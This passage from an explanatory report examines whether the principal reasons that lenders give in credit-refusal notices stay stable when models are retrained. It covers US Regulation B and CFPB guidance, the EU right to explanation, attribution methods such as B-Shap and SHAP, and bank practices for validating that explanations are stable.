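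The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Here are both methods applied to the refused applicant on the scorecard with tree-chosen bands, using invented averages.

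| Feature | Applicant | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | −13 | −3 | 10 | +4 | 17 |
| Card balances | −12 | −4 | 8 | +3 | 15 |
| Debt load | −5 | −4 | 1 | +1 | 6 |
| Income | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The third reason is income under one method and debt load under the other. Both lists would comply, although they come from the same model and the same application. (The earlier examples simply listed the most negative points, which amounts to comparing the applicant with an average of zero.)

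A lender can use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method. The CFPB (2014) states in the introduction to the commentary that the Act protects a lender that complies with the commentary in good faith.

### The withdrawn circulars and who enforces the duty

The CFPB, which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, even if the lenders don't fully understand the algorithms. According to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, the CFPB did not explain how lenders could comply, and Circular 2023-03 was an attempt to fill the gap. In the second circular, according to a legal blog post, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's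 *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they often can't rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms. A broad label such as "purchasing history" might also be too vague if particular purchases had counted against the applicant.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons: the Bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, it is cutting back on enforcement, and it does not think reliance on the documents justifies keeping them. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the Bureau did not question what any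 of the documents said.

The duty to give reasons remains. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not refusal notices. Shanklin and colleagues also report that the amendments left the notice requirements in place, and the commentary on reasons was still there in August 2026. The warning about checklists still applies without the circular, because the instructions for the sample forms, copied on CustomsMobile, state that ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender did not actually use that factor.

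The CFPB may have restated its position since then, but the evidence is poor. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03, from May 2022. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. The two circulars are close enough in number, month and content that the report may be a mistake.

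Enforcement depends more on other agencies and the states now that the CFPB is doing less, as the CFPB itself noted when it withdrew the circulars. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting had discriminatory effects and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The attorney general did not allege that the reasons changed after retraining, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

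According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to tell customers when AI affects a decision about them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A full list of data should change less with retraining than a short list of reasons. The refused applicant's two scorecards share five of their seven features, whereas the two lists of three reasons share only the late payment. But the full list doesn't tell the applicant which items mattered.

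### The Wells Fargo procedure

For boosted trees and neural networks, a bank needs another way to measure how much each factor contributed to a refusal. In 2022 Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo proposed one called B-Shap, short for baseline Shapley, and the bank later applied for a patent. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the bank does the following:

1. It groups related features into factors that can serve as reasons in a letter. Several measures of credit history might form one factor.
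2. It chooses a reference applicant, a profile that it would approve.
3. Starting from the reference, it switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values and records how much each switch raises the log odds of default. It averages each factor's effect over every possible order.
4. It lists the factors with the largest averages.

On a points scorecard the order makes no difference, so B-Shap simply subtracts one set of points from another. If the reference applicant has the average points of people who narrowly passed, the result matches the first official method. B-Shap can also avoid explainer randomness, because it uses one fixed reference instead of a random sample of borrowers. With 15 factors there are only 32,768 combinations, so the bank can evaluate all of them instead of sampling.

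Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 8 per cent. Its model gives the reference applicant log odds of −3.0, a risk of 4.7 per cent, and the refused applicant −1.4, a risk of 19.8 per cent. The difference to explain is 1.6. Changing only late payments from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's adds 0.5, and changing only card use adds 0.2, but changing both adds 1.3. Income adds 0.3 in any order. Averaged over the possible orders, late payments contribute 0.8 and card use 0.5.

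The bank then retrains. The new model gives both people the same risk as before, but it no longer includes the interaction and relies more on income. Alternatively, the bank keeps the old model and picks a new reference applicant, who has the same card use as the refused applicant and otherwise matches the first reference. The old model estimates this person's risk at 5.7 per cent, so the bank would approve them too.

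| Factor | Old model, old reference | Retrained model, old reference | Old model, new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Card use | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Income | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Gap in log odds** | **1.6** | **1.6** | **1.4** |

In a letter with two reasons, either change replaces card use with income, and the applicant couldn't tell from the letter which change the bank had made. The bank might also make both at once, for instance if it defines its reference by percentiles of recent applicants and updates them whenever it retrains. Keeping the old reference would separate the two effects, as long as the new model would still approve the reference applicant.

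Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, and because the first official method uses people who narrowly passed. Nair's team discussed such a reference, but their illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. A refused applicant may fall short of a very strong one on factors that would not have stopped an adequate applicant from getting the loan.

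How a bank groups features also affects whether the stated reasons survive retraining. In the earlier two-feature example, a single factor covering utilisation and balance would contribute 1.4 under either model, so the letter would not change. A factor as broad as "credit record" would hardly ever change, but it would tell the applicant almost nothing, and Regulation B requires specific reasons.

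### Can two different notices both comply?

A bank might refuse two people with identical applications, one the day before it switches to a retrained model and the other the day after, and give them different reasons. Both notices can comply, because each describes the factors scored by the model that made the decision, and neither the regulation nor the commentary requires a lender to compare notices over time. The bank would be more likely to break the law if it repeated the old reason in the second notice when the new model had given that factor little weight.

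One could object that a principal reason should not be an accident of training. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes legislative history of the Act in which Congress expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". If card balances count against an applicant under one random seed but not another, a letter citing them reveals more about the bank's model than about the applicant's credit.

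That is a reasonable argument for changing the rules, but the current ones give it little support. They require a lender to disclose the factors it *actually* scored, and the commentary accepts reasons that seem unrelated to creditworthiness. The Act's other purpose, discouraging discrimination, also depends more on the reasons being accurate than on their being stable, because a lender that has to disclose the real basis for each decision is less free to act on a forbidden one, even if the basis changes from year to year.

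Two different notices from the *same* model are harder to defend. Two SHAP runs on one model gave Alice, the German Credit applicant, two sets of three top features with no overlap. A notice based on either run would omit three principal reasons if all six features qualified, and at least one notice would be wrong if only three did. The commentary allows a bank to use its own method if the results are substantially similar to those of either official method. The official methods can themselves disagree, but two lists with no overlap could hardly both pass that test unless the official methods disagreed just as completely. Explainer randomness therefore looks like a greater legal risk than explanation instability, although no court or regulator appears to have ruled on either.

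An applicant who receives only a notice of the right to reasons has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A bank that retrains every month may have replaced the model by then. It must still give the applicant the reasons for the old model's decision, so it has to store either those reasons or everything it needs to recompute them.

### Acting on a reason that no longer counts

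Barocas and colleagues point out that advice to applicants is useful only if the model stays stable. Borrowers may change their behaviour in response to the reasons lenders give them, which alters the data and leads to more retraining.

The applicant who paid down their cards before the bank switched scorecards gained nothing by it. Acting on a reason can also leave an applicant worse off. Someone refused because of income may spend a year finding a better-paid job, but the retrained model may give more weight to time in the current job, which is now close to zero. The job change could count against them even without retraining. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example in which a higher-paying job shortens the applicant's length of employment, a feature left out of the explanation, so the applicant is still refused.

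How much retraining matters depends on what the reasons are for. Barocas and colleagues contrast principal reasons with **counterfactual explanations**, which identify a change that would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. Principal reasons mainly justify a past decision, so retraining doesn't make them untrue. But it can make a counterfactual explanation useless, because that explanation is meant to guide what the applicant does next.

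Many applicants will treat the principal reasons as guidance, but the notices are poorly suited to that. They need not state how much a factor has to change, or in which direction. Neither official method measures how far the applicant was from approval. An applicant could therefore act on every reason in the letter and still not qualify under the same model.

Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender would have to grant the credit, even if the model has changed since. Barocas and colleagues report this argument without endorsing it.

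The cost of such a promise would depend on why the model changed. If the bank only changed the random seed, the old model is about as accurate as the new one, and honouring its advice should cost little on average. If the model changed because people like this applicant now default more often after a recession, the bank would knowingly be making bad loans. The bank could set an expiry date or require that nothing else in the application gets worse, but it would have to state those conditions at the start. An ordinary US notice could not work as a promise, because one that cites only "income" does not specify what the applicant would have to achieve.

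### Advice that holds across many models

A lender could instead look for advice that should still work after it retrains. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, present a method that finds the smallest change to an application that every model in an approximate Rashomon set would approve. For a linear model in which higher scores are better, the recommended profile $x_c$ solves

$$\min_{x_c}\ \lVert x_c-x_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta^{\top}x_c-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x_c^{\top}H^{-1}x_c}\ \ge\ t$$

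Here $x_0$ is the current application, $\hat\theta$ holds the fitted model's coefficients, $t$ is the pass mark and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance that defines the set. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the training error rises as the coefficients move away from $\hat\theta$. The square root is a safety margin, equal to the furthest that any model in the approximate set could score the new profile below the fitted model's score. If the pass mark is 1 and the margin is 0.4, the new profile must score at least 1.4 under the fitted model.

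The margin is large where the data barely constrain the coefficients, as with card utilisation and balance in the two-feature example. The method therefore tends to avoid advice that would lower one of these features and leave the other high.

Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on neural networks trained on FICO's data and German Credit. They retrained the networks with different seeds and counted advice as successful only if every retrained model within the tolerance approved the applicant who followed it. They compared ElliCE with delta-robustness, which protects against limited changes to a network's weights, and T:Rex, which favours profiles where predictions vary little. A larger distance between the applicant's current profile and the recommended one means that the applicant has more to change.

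| Method | FICO: advice that held | FICO: distance | German Credit: advice that held | German Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 3.48 |
| Delta-robustness | 100% | 4.00 | 98% | 3.45 |
| T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 99% | 3.47 |

The methods performed almost equally on German Credit. On FICO's data, T:Rex's recommendations required less change from applicants, but about one in six failed under at least one retrained model.

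Advice that must hold across a wider range of models requires applicants to change more. In a harsher test on FICO's data, the researchers perturbed the network's weights to find more varied models. ElliCE's advice still always held, but the required change rose from a distance of 3.53 to 5.06, while almost none of T:Rex's advice held. For linear models, the researchers prove that the required change grows as the tolerance widens. Applicants would often be told to do more than they need to for the next model to approve them, and some might give up on a loan they could have had.

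These results probably overstate how well the advice would last at a bank. The retraining test changed the random seed but not the borrowers, so it did not include a recession or a new year of lending. For neural networks, the mathematical guarantee covers only changes to the last layer. The method also requires a model that can be trained by gradient descent, which excludes standard boosted trees. It needs sensible limits on what it may recommend, too, since it advised one German Credit applicant to change their age. Once the researchers fixed age and limited the number of changes, the method recommended a smaller, shorter loan.

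A US lender could add such advice to a refusal letter but would still have to give the principal reasons. The easiest thing to change may not be what counted most against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual advice can conceal that a decision depended mainly on things the applicant cannot change, including race. A letter that gives both should clearly distinguish the reasons for the refusal from the advice.

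### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

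The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

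The ruling, like the US commentary, concerns what the company did. A bank that has since retrained its model would therefore have to explain the old one, and anything it tells the applicant about how different data would have changed the result applies only to that past decision. The Court did not require explanations to stay the same between models, but a bank that can no longer reconstruct the old model's decision would struggle to answer a request for an explanation.

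Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the lender to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Because the GDPR right is aimed at fully automated decisions, Article 86 may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with help from a model. Article 86 also concerns the decision already taken and does not mention retraining.

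The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside the chapter the Commission proposed to postpone, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. Lenders therefore need to check the Act's current consolidated text, including any transitional provisions, to find out when applicants can use the right.

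## How do banks build and govern models to keep explanations stable?

Since the law doesn't require the reasons for refusing credit to stay the same when a model is retrained, a bank has to decide how stable it wants them to be. It can build models that have fewer equally accurate alternatives, average over many models, or replace its model less often. Some of these steps reduce accuracy, and researchers have tested few of them on credit data.

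### Removing or grouping correlated features

Features that can replace each other cause much of the instability, so a developer can start by including fewer of them. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) lists several ways to choose features. Developers can filter out features before training, for example by analysing correlations, or use lasso and ridge penalties during training. They can also test whether a feature still helps predict default once the others are known.

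In the earlier two-feature example, card utilisation and card balance have a correlation of 0.95, and the best model gives each a weight of 0.35. If the developer drops balance and refits, utilisation gets a weight of about 0.68 and the mean squared error rises by 0.012. That is 2.5 per cent of the variance in the original score, or about twice the error that models A and B add. In return, retraining can no longer shift weight between the two features.

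The choice of which feature to drop is still arbitrary. If the developer had dropped utilisation instead, refusal letters would cite balance. The reasons stay stable only if the bank keeps the same features each time it retrains, but a lasso penalty can drop a different feature on each new sample. Testing features one at a time has a similar weakness, because each of two close substitutes can look redundant once the other is known.

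Grouping the two features into one average doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, because the best model already weights them equally. With real data, averaging discards whatever the two features predict separately. A bank can also keep the model unchanged and add up the two features' attributions when it writes the letter. As in the earlier example, this gives the same total under models A and B when an applicant's utilisation and balance are equally high, but not for the few applicants with one high and the other average.

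Sudjianto and Zhang also describe principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated features with a few weighted combinations. That may suit a model that only ranks applicants, but a bank can't usefully cite "the second component" as a reason in a refusal letter.

### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect so that higher card use, for example, can never lower the estimated risk. For boosted trees, the training program rejects any split that would violate the constraint.

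A monotonic constraint can prevent a feature from counting against an applicant in one model and in their favour in the next. For example, a bank can require that estimated risk never falls as a borrower uses more of their card limit. Suppose SHAP compares the applicant with a single reference person who uses less of their limit. Switching card use to the applicant's value can then only raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, whichever other features SHAP has already switched. The Shapley value for card use averages those changes, so it can't be negative in any model retrained with the same constraint. If SHAP uses a background sample of many borrowers, the guarantee covers only applicants whose card use is at least as high as everyone's in the sample.

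The constraint does much less to limit the size of the effect. Models A and B both satisfy it, since all their weights are positive, but their top reasons still differ. If the bank accepts an extra mean squared error of 0.02, the weight on utilisation can be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.80. Requiring both weights to be non-negative only narrows that range to 0 to 0.77.

If the assumed direction is right, the constraint mostly removes chance patterns and may not reduce accuracy. If it is wrong, the model can miss real patterns. For example, someone who never uses a card might be riskier than someone who uses one a little, but a model can't learn this if its predicted risk can only rise with card use.

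The credit bureau Equifax markets neural networks that it constrains in this way, under the name NeuroDecision, and says they can produce reasons for refusal. This is a vendor's claim, and it does not address whether those reasons would stay the same after the model is retrained.

### Interpretable models

In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), two members of Wells Fargo's model risk group, recommend that banks generally adopt interpretable models, because a black box with a separate explanation can be harder to defend to supervisors. They propose judging a design by how it represents each feature's effect and what limits it places on the model's structure, and they apply this approach to a neural network that predicts default on home loans.

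Many of these designs restrict the model to a sum of simple parts:

$$f(x)=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $g_j$ is a curve showing how one feature affects the score, and each $g_{jk}$ is the extra effect of a pair of features. A boosted model whose trees split only once has this form without the pair terms, because each tree uses a single feature. Trees with two levels of splits can add pair terms. GAMI-Net, one of the designs that Sudjianto and Zhang review, uses small neural networks to fit the curves and a limited number of pair terms.

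Like a scorecard, an additive model of this kind avoids explainer randomness, but its explanations can still be unstable. Its practical advantage is that changes are easy to see. A validator can plot last year's and this year's curves for card use together and ask the developer to explain the difference.

Sudjianto and Zhang also treat some neural networks as interpretable. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides applicants into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Software can extract that formula to explain the network's output exactly, without SHAP or LIME. But the formula can still differ between equally accurate networks, as the slopes did in Brunet and colleagues' experiment.

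Interpretable models can match boosted trees in accuracy, as one did on FICO's data. In their 2024 paper, Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing each candidate with both simpler and more complex models, and choosing an interpretable one if it performs about as well. The paper draws on their experience managing model risk but does not state Wells Fargo's policy. By then, Sudjianto had moved to H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software.

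### Averaging over many seeds

A bank that wants to keep a neural network can train many copies with different seeds and combine them. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) take a majority vote, but the ensemble abstains if a split at least that wide would occur more than 5 per cent of the time when the two outcomes were equally likely. With ten models, a split of 9 to 1 or wider would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so the ensemble gives an answer, but a split of 8 to 2 or wider would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so it abstains. With 20 models, 15 votes are enough. With five, even a unanimous vote fails the test, so the ensemble always abstains.

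The researchers trained 500 networks per dataset that differed only in their starting weights, then drew sets of them at random.

| | German Credit | Taiwanese card data |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants on whom 24 single networks do not all agree | 57% | 8.2% |
| Abstentions, 10 networks | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Abstentions, 20 networks | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy of a plain majority vote, 20 networks | 74.7% | 82.2% |
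| Accuracy of the selective ensemble, 20 networks, counting abstentions as errors | 66.4% | 81.0% |

When they did not abstain, the selective ensembles never gave conflicting predictions on the test data. The plain vote was about as accurate as a single network on the Taiwanese data, so the main drawback there is that selective ensembles leave some applications without a prediction. A lender still has to decide those applications another way, such as by sending them to a loan officer.

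Explanations varied a lot from one network to another. For the same German Credit applicant, two networks shared on average only 1.4 of their five most important features, compared with 1.0 for one network's explanations of two different applicants. In the Taiwanese data, the figures were 3.8 and 2.8. On average across the study's seven datasets, using the mean attributions of an ensemble roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. The researchers tested only neural networks and used the slope of the prediction for each feature as its attribution, not SHAP.

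Averaging attributions over several training runs stabilises their sizes more reliably than their ranking. Suppose each run is equally likely to produce model A or model B. The applicant's attribution for utilisation is then 1.2 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 20 runs, it is about 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.11. But the average for balance is also about 0.7, so the top reason depends on whether A or B came up more often. A bank could treat the two reasons as tied and report both.

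The bank must also use the ensemble to make its decisions. For a model that averages the scores of 20 networks, the Shapley values are exactly the average of the networks' Shapley values, so the averaged explanation is faithful to that model. If the bank decides with one network and explains with 20, its refusal letters describe a model it did not use for the decision, which would conflict with the US requirement to report the factors actually scored. Using the ensemble for decisions means the bank has to run and validate 20 networks instead of one.

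Haghighat and colleagues propose ways to reduce a set of conflicting models to a single model. In one method, they find the two models that disagree most and a group of validation cases on which one consistently predicts higher than the other. They correct whichever model predicts worse for that group, then repeat the process. A developer can then train an interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. Reconciling the models makes their predictions agree, but the reasons for those predictions can still differ between models.

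Another of their methods relabels training cases whose outcome contradicts what all the good models predict. This is a poor fit for credit because a borrower with a clean record who lost a job and defaulted could be relabeled as having repaid, and the bank would then underestimate the risk of similar borrowers.

### Limiting change under new data

Averaging over seeds doesn't help when the data change, since all the new networks may move together. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied which training choices limit that movement in neural networks. One is weight decay, which penalises large weights in much the same way as a ridge penalty does in a regression. Apart from a small constant, they show that the change in a network's parameters is at most

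$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters before and after the update, $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the distance between the old and new data, $L$ is how sharply the old network responds to small changes in its inputs, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the limit. A second result uses the change in parameters to limit how much the explanations can change, and this limit is tighter for networks whose output curves gradually as the inputs change. The proof assumes fine-tuning, in which developers start the new training from the old network's weights.

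The experiments included FICO's data on 9,871 applicants. The researchers added small random errors to the training records to imitate new data, then retrained the model from scratch with the same starting weights. With ordinary settings, SHAP's top three features and their directions matched between the original and retrained models for only 19 per cent of the applicants tested. On average, 64 per cent of one model's top three features appeared in the other's top three with the same direction. Kernel SHAP has to sample when there are 23 features, so its randomness may account for some of the disagreement.

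Among models of similar accuracy, heavier weight decay and smoother networks made explanations more stable. The clearest figures come from a life expectancy dataset, where the new data came from real later years. When the researchers retrained from scratch, the average change in the slopes fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.003 at the heaviest setting. That overstates the benefit, because weight decay also shrinks the slopes, leaving less to change. On FICO's data, however, the top five features also matched more often, which shrinking every slope equally would not cause.

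Meyer and colleagues recommend using the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy and, where possible, fine-tuning the existing model instead of retraining from scratch. On the life-expectancy data, fine-tuning more than halved the change in parameters at one setting, from 3.50 to 1.53, but reduced the change in slopes only from 0.150 to 0.122. Keeping the new model close to the old one can carry over patterns that no longer hold, for example after a recession, when a bank may want the reasons it gives for credit decisions to change. Their theory does not cover boosted trees, which many lenders use.

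### Seeds, freezes and challengers

A bank that records its random seeds can rebuild an old model and recompute the reasons it gave an applicant. But fixing the seed makes an explanation repeatable, not less arbitrary. The bank can choose the seed before training so nobody can try several and keep the one with the most convenient explanation. Using the same seed when retraining removes one source of change, though the new records can still alter the reasons.

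**Freezing a model** between scheduled reviews keeps the reasons constant for longer. Applicants who reapply six months after a refusal always face a different model if the bank retrains monthly, but half of them face the same one if it retrains once a year and refusals are spread evenly. A frozen model may become less accurate, so the bank's policy should allow early retraining if monitoring shows a decline.

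Freezing a model also gives reviewers time to finish. Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price loans, agreed in 2020 to an independent review, led by the law firm Relman Colfax, of whether its model discriminated. In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the firm identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants at comparable accuracy. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the firm recommended its method for finding alternatives instead of the alternative itself. A bank could likewise update a model before a validator finishes examining the model's explanations.

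A challenger model scores the same applications as the model in use but doesn't decide any of them. Upstart makes a similar comparison using past loans. It trains both its current design and the candidate design on the newest data, then compares their errors on at least 15 matched test samples. This separates the benefit of a new design from the benefit of newer data. If a bank also recorded each model's reasons for refusal, it could begin to separate the effects of the new design on explanations from those of the newer data.

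According to the 2022 report, Upstart generally adopts a candidate model only if it is significantly more accurate than the current one, and typically only if the gain is large enough to justify an update. A rule like this would prevent most updates in which only the random seed changes. It works less well if developers try many seeds. If 20 candidates were no better than the current model and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the test, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time.

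**Fresh validation** needs a trigger that doesn't depend on accuracy alone. One workable policy would define a routine refit as one that changes only the training records, not the features, their encoding, the constraints or the settings. Routine refits would get a short review that includes the reasons given for refusing credit, and any other change would get full validation. A lender can also test each new version for something other than accuracy. Upstart, for example, tests for discriminatory effects before every model update, according to the monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

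### How much accuracy to give up

A bank that chooses a slightly less accurate model because its explanations are stable has to decide how much accuracy it can give up. Upstart and its monitor spent years on how much accuracy to give up to reduce discrimination, and never agreed.

The monitor calculated that the current model's measured error would vary by about 10 points either way between test samples, on Upstart's confidential error measure. It treated any alternative model whose error fell within that range as comparable. Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same samples and to count a statistically significant difference as real. It argued that the monitor's approach would compromise accuracy, on which its funding from lenders and investors depends.

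Upstart's method is better at detecting which model is more accurate on the test data, because chance variation in the samples affects both models alike. The monitor objected that such a difference may be too small to matter in practice. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used to build them, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This is weak evidence that small losses in accuracy generally disappear, because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and the researchers chose the alternative's features partly using later data.

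The monitor reports that some other lenders are more flexible, accepting an alternative model unless it lowers a measure of accuracy, such as the KS statistic, by more than a set amount, such as 5 per cent. A lender with that limit would consider nearly all of Lin and Wang's 100 card-default models accurate enough, so it would have little basis for rejecting a model with more stable reasons as too inaccurate.

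### What is publicly known of practice

The broadest evidence on practice comes from surveys of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The third, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), received responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent used some explanation method and 64 per cent used SHAP. Gradient boosting, which includes boosted trees, made up 32 per cent of all uses, more than any other model type.

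Eighty-eight per cent of firms also reported tracking their models' accuracy and related measures, and 72 per cent reported tracking robustness and stability. The published results do not show whether "stability" included explanations. The figures also cover every use of AI, from fraud detection to IT, so they may not describe credit models well.

The 2024 paper by Sudjianto and Zhang suggests that stability tests often leave out explanations. It advises banks to retrain a model with different random seeds and regards the model as stable if its *performance* stays similar, so a bank could pass a set of models that produce different reasons. *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring* (du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer, 2024) notes a lack of practical examples and finds that recent work mostly offers principles. None of these accounts describes what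 a bank did after finding that retraining had changed its reasons for refusing credit.

The Bank of England's fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found 86 per cent adoption among UK financial firms, up from 75 per cent in 2024 (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI is now in more than half of the systems that matter most to firms. A bank that buys its credit model can still freeze the version it uses, if the contract allows, and run a challenger model beside it. But it needs the vendor's cooperation to constrain the model, average over random seeds or change how the model is trained.

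## How can a validator test whether explanations are stable?

A validator can retrain the model several times, check that the new models are about as accurate as the old one, and compare the explanations for why each one rejects the same applicants. No supervisor has published such a test, but banks may already do part of the work. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend trying different seeds and checking the performance of models rebuilt from bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the original data and can include the same borrower more than once. A team that follows their advice only has to keep the extra models and compute attributions for them.

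### The procedure

1. State what the bank uses the explanation for. If it is for refusal letters, compare only features that count against the applicant, and only as many as a letter lists.
2. Set the accuracy tolerance and the limits on change before training anything, so nobody can choose limits that the model already meets.
3. Train two sets of models with the current settings. Change only the seed in one set and only the sample of borrowers in the other.
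4. Measure every model on the same held-out borrowers, and drop any that fall outside the tolerance.
5. Explain the same applicants with each remaining model, using one background sample and one set of explainer settings.
6. Return to the current model and rerun the explainer with several different background samples.
7. Compare both amounts of change with what random reordering would produce.
8. Repeat the comparisons for separate groups of applicants, including those close to the cut-off.

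Steps 5 and 6 follow the design Hwang and colleagues used to separate explanation instability from explainer randomness. Step 5 has to use the same background sample for every model, because if the sample came from each model's own training data, the explainer would change along with the model. A bank that always uses one stored background sample, with no other randomness in its explainer, will produce the same reasons every time it explains the same decision. For that bank, step 6 shows how much the reasons depend on the choice of background sample.

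*Statistical stability indices for LIME* proposes two measures for step 6. One is the average share of features that two runs have in common. The other is how often two runs give overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient. The researchers ran LIME ten times per applicant on a model of Italian loan applications.

This procedure differs from testing small changes to an applicant's data. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measured how much explanations change when the inputs change slightly and the model stays fixed. A model can pass that test and still give different reasons after retraining.

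### A worked example

All the figures for the bank in this example are invented. The bank uses boosted trees with 12 features, refuses applicants whose estimated default risk is above 8 per cent, and lists four reasons in each letter. Its current model has an AUC of 0.782, and the bank will accept a difference of up to 0.005. The team trains six models on bootstrap samples. One has an AUC of 0.774, so the team drops it. The other five range from 0.779 to 0.784. For one refused applicant, they give these reasons:

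| Model | Reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments, card use, debt load, income |
| 2 | Late payments, card use, debt load, income |
| 3 | Late payments, card use, debt load, length of history |
| 4 | Late payments, card use, income, length of history |
| 5 | Late payments, card use, debt load, recent inquiries |

Five models make ten pairs. Models 1 and 2 have the same reasons, so their Jaccard distance is 0. In eight pairs, the lists share three of five distinct reasons, for a distance of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Models 4 and 5 share two of six, for a distance of 0.67. The ten distances average 0.39.

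The team then reruns the explainer five times on the current model. Four runs give the same list as model 1, and the other replaces income with length of history. Four of the ten pairs of runs therefore have a distance of 0.4 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.16. For this applicant, retraining changes the reasons more than rerunning the explainer does.

The team also counts how often each reason appears, because an average doesn't show which ones a reader can rely on. Late payments and card use are on all five models' lists, debt load is on four, income on three, length of history on two and recent inquiries on one. Hwang and colleagues use the term "stable core" for features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs. By the same four-of-five threshold, three of this applicant's reasons are stable and the fourth depends on the training sample.

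The ten distances are not independent, because each model appears in four of them. Leaving out one model at a time gives average distances from 0.33 to 0.44. Testing more applicants doesn't fix this, because the explanations would still come from the same five models.

#### From distances to a finding

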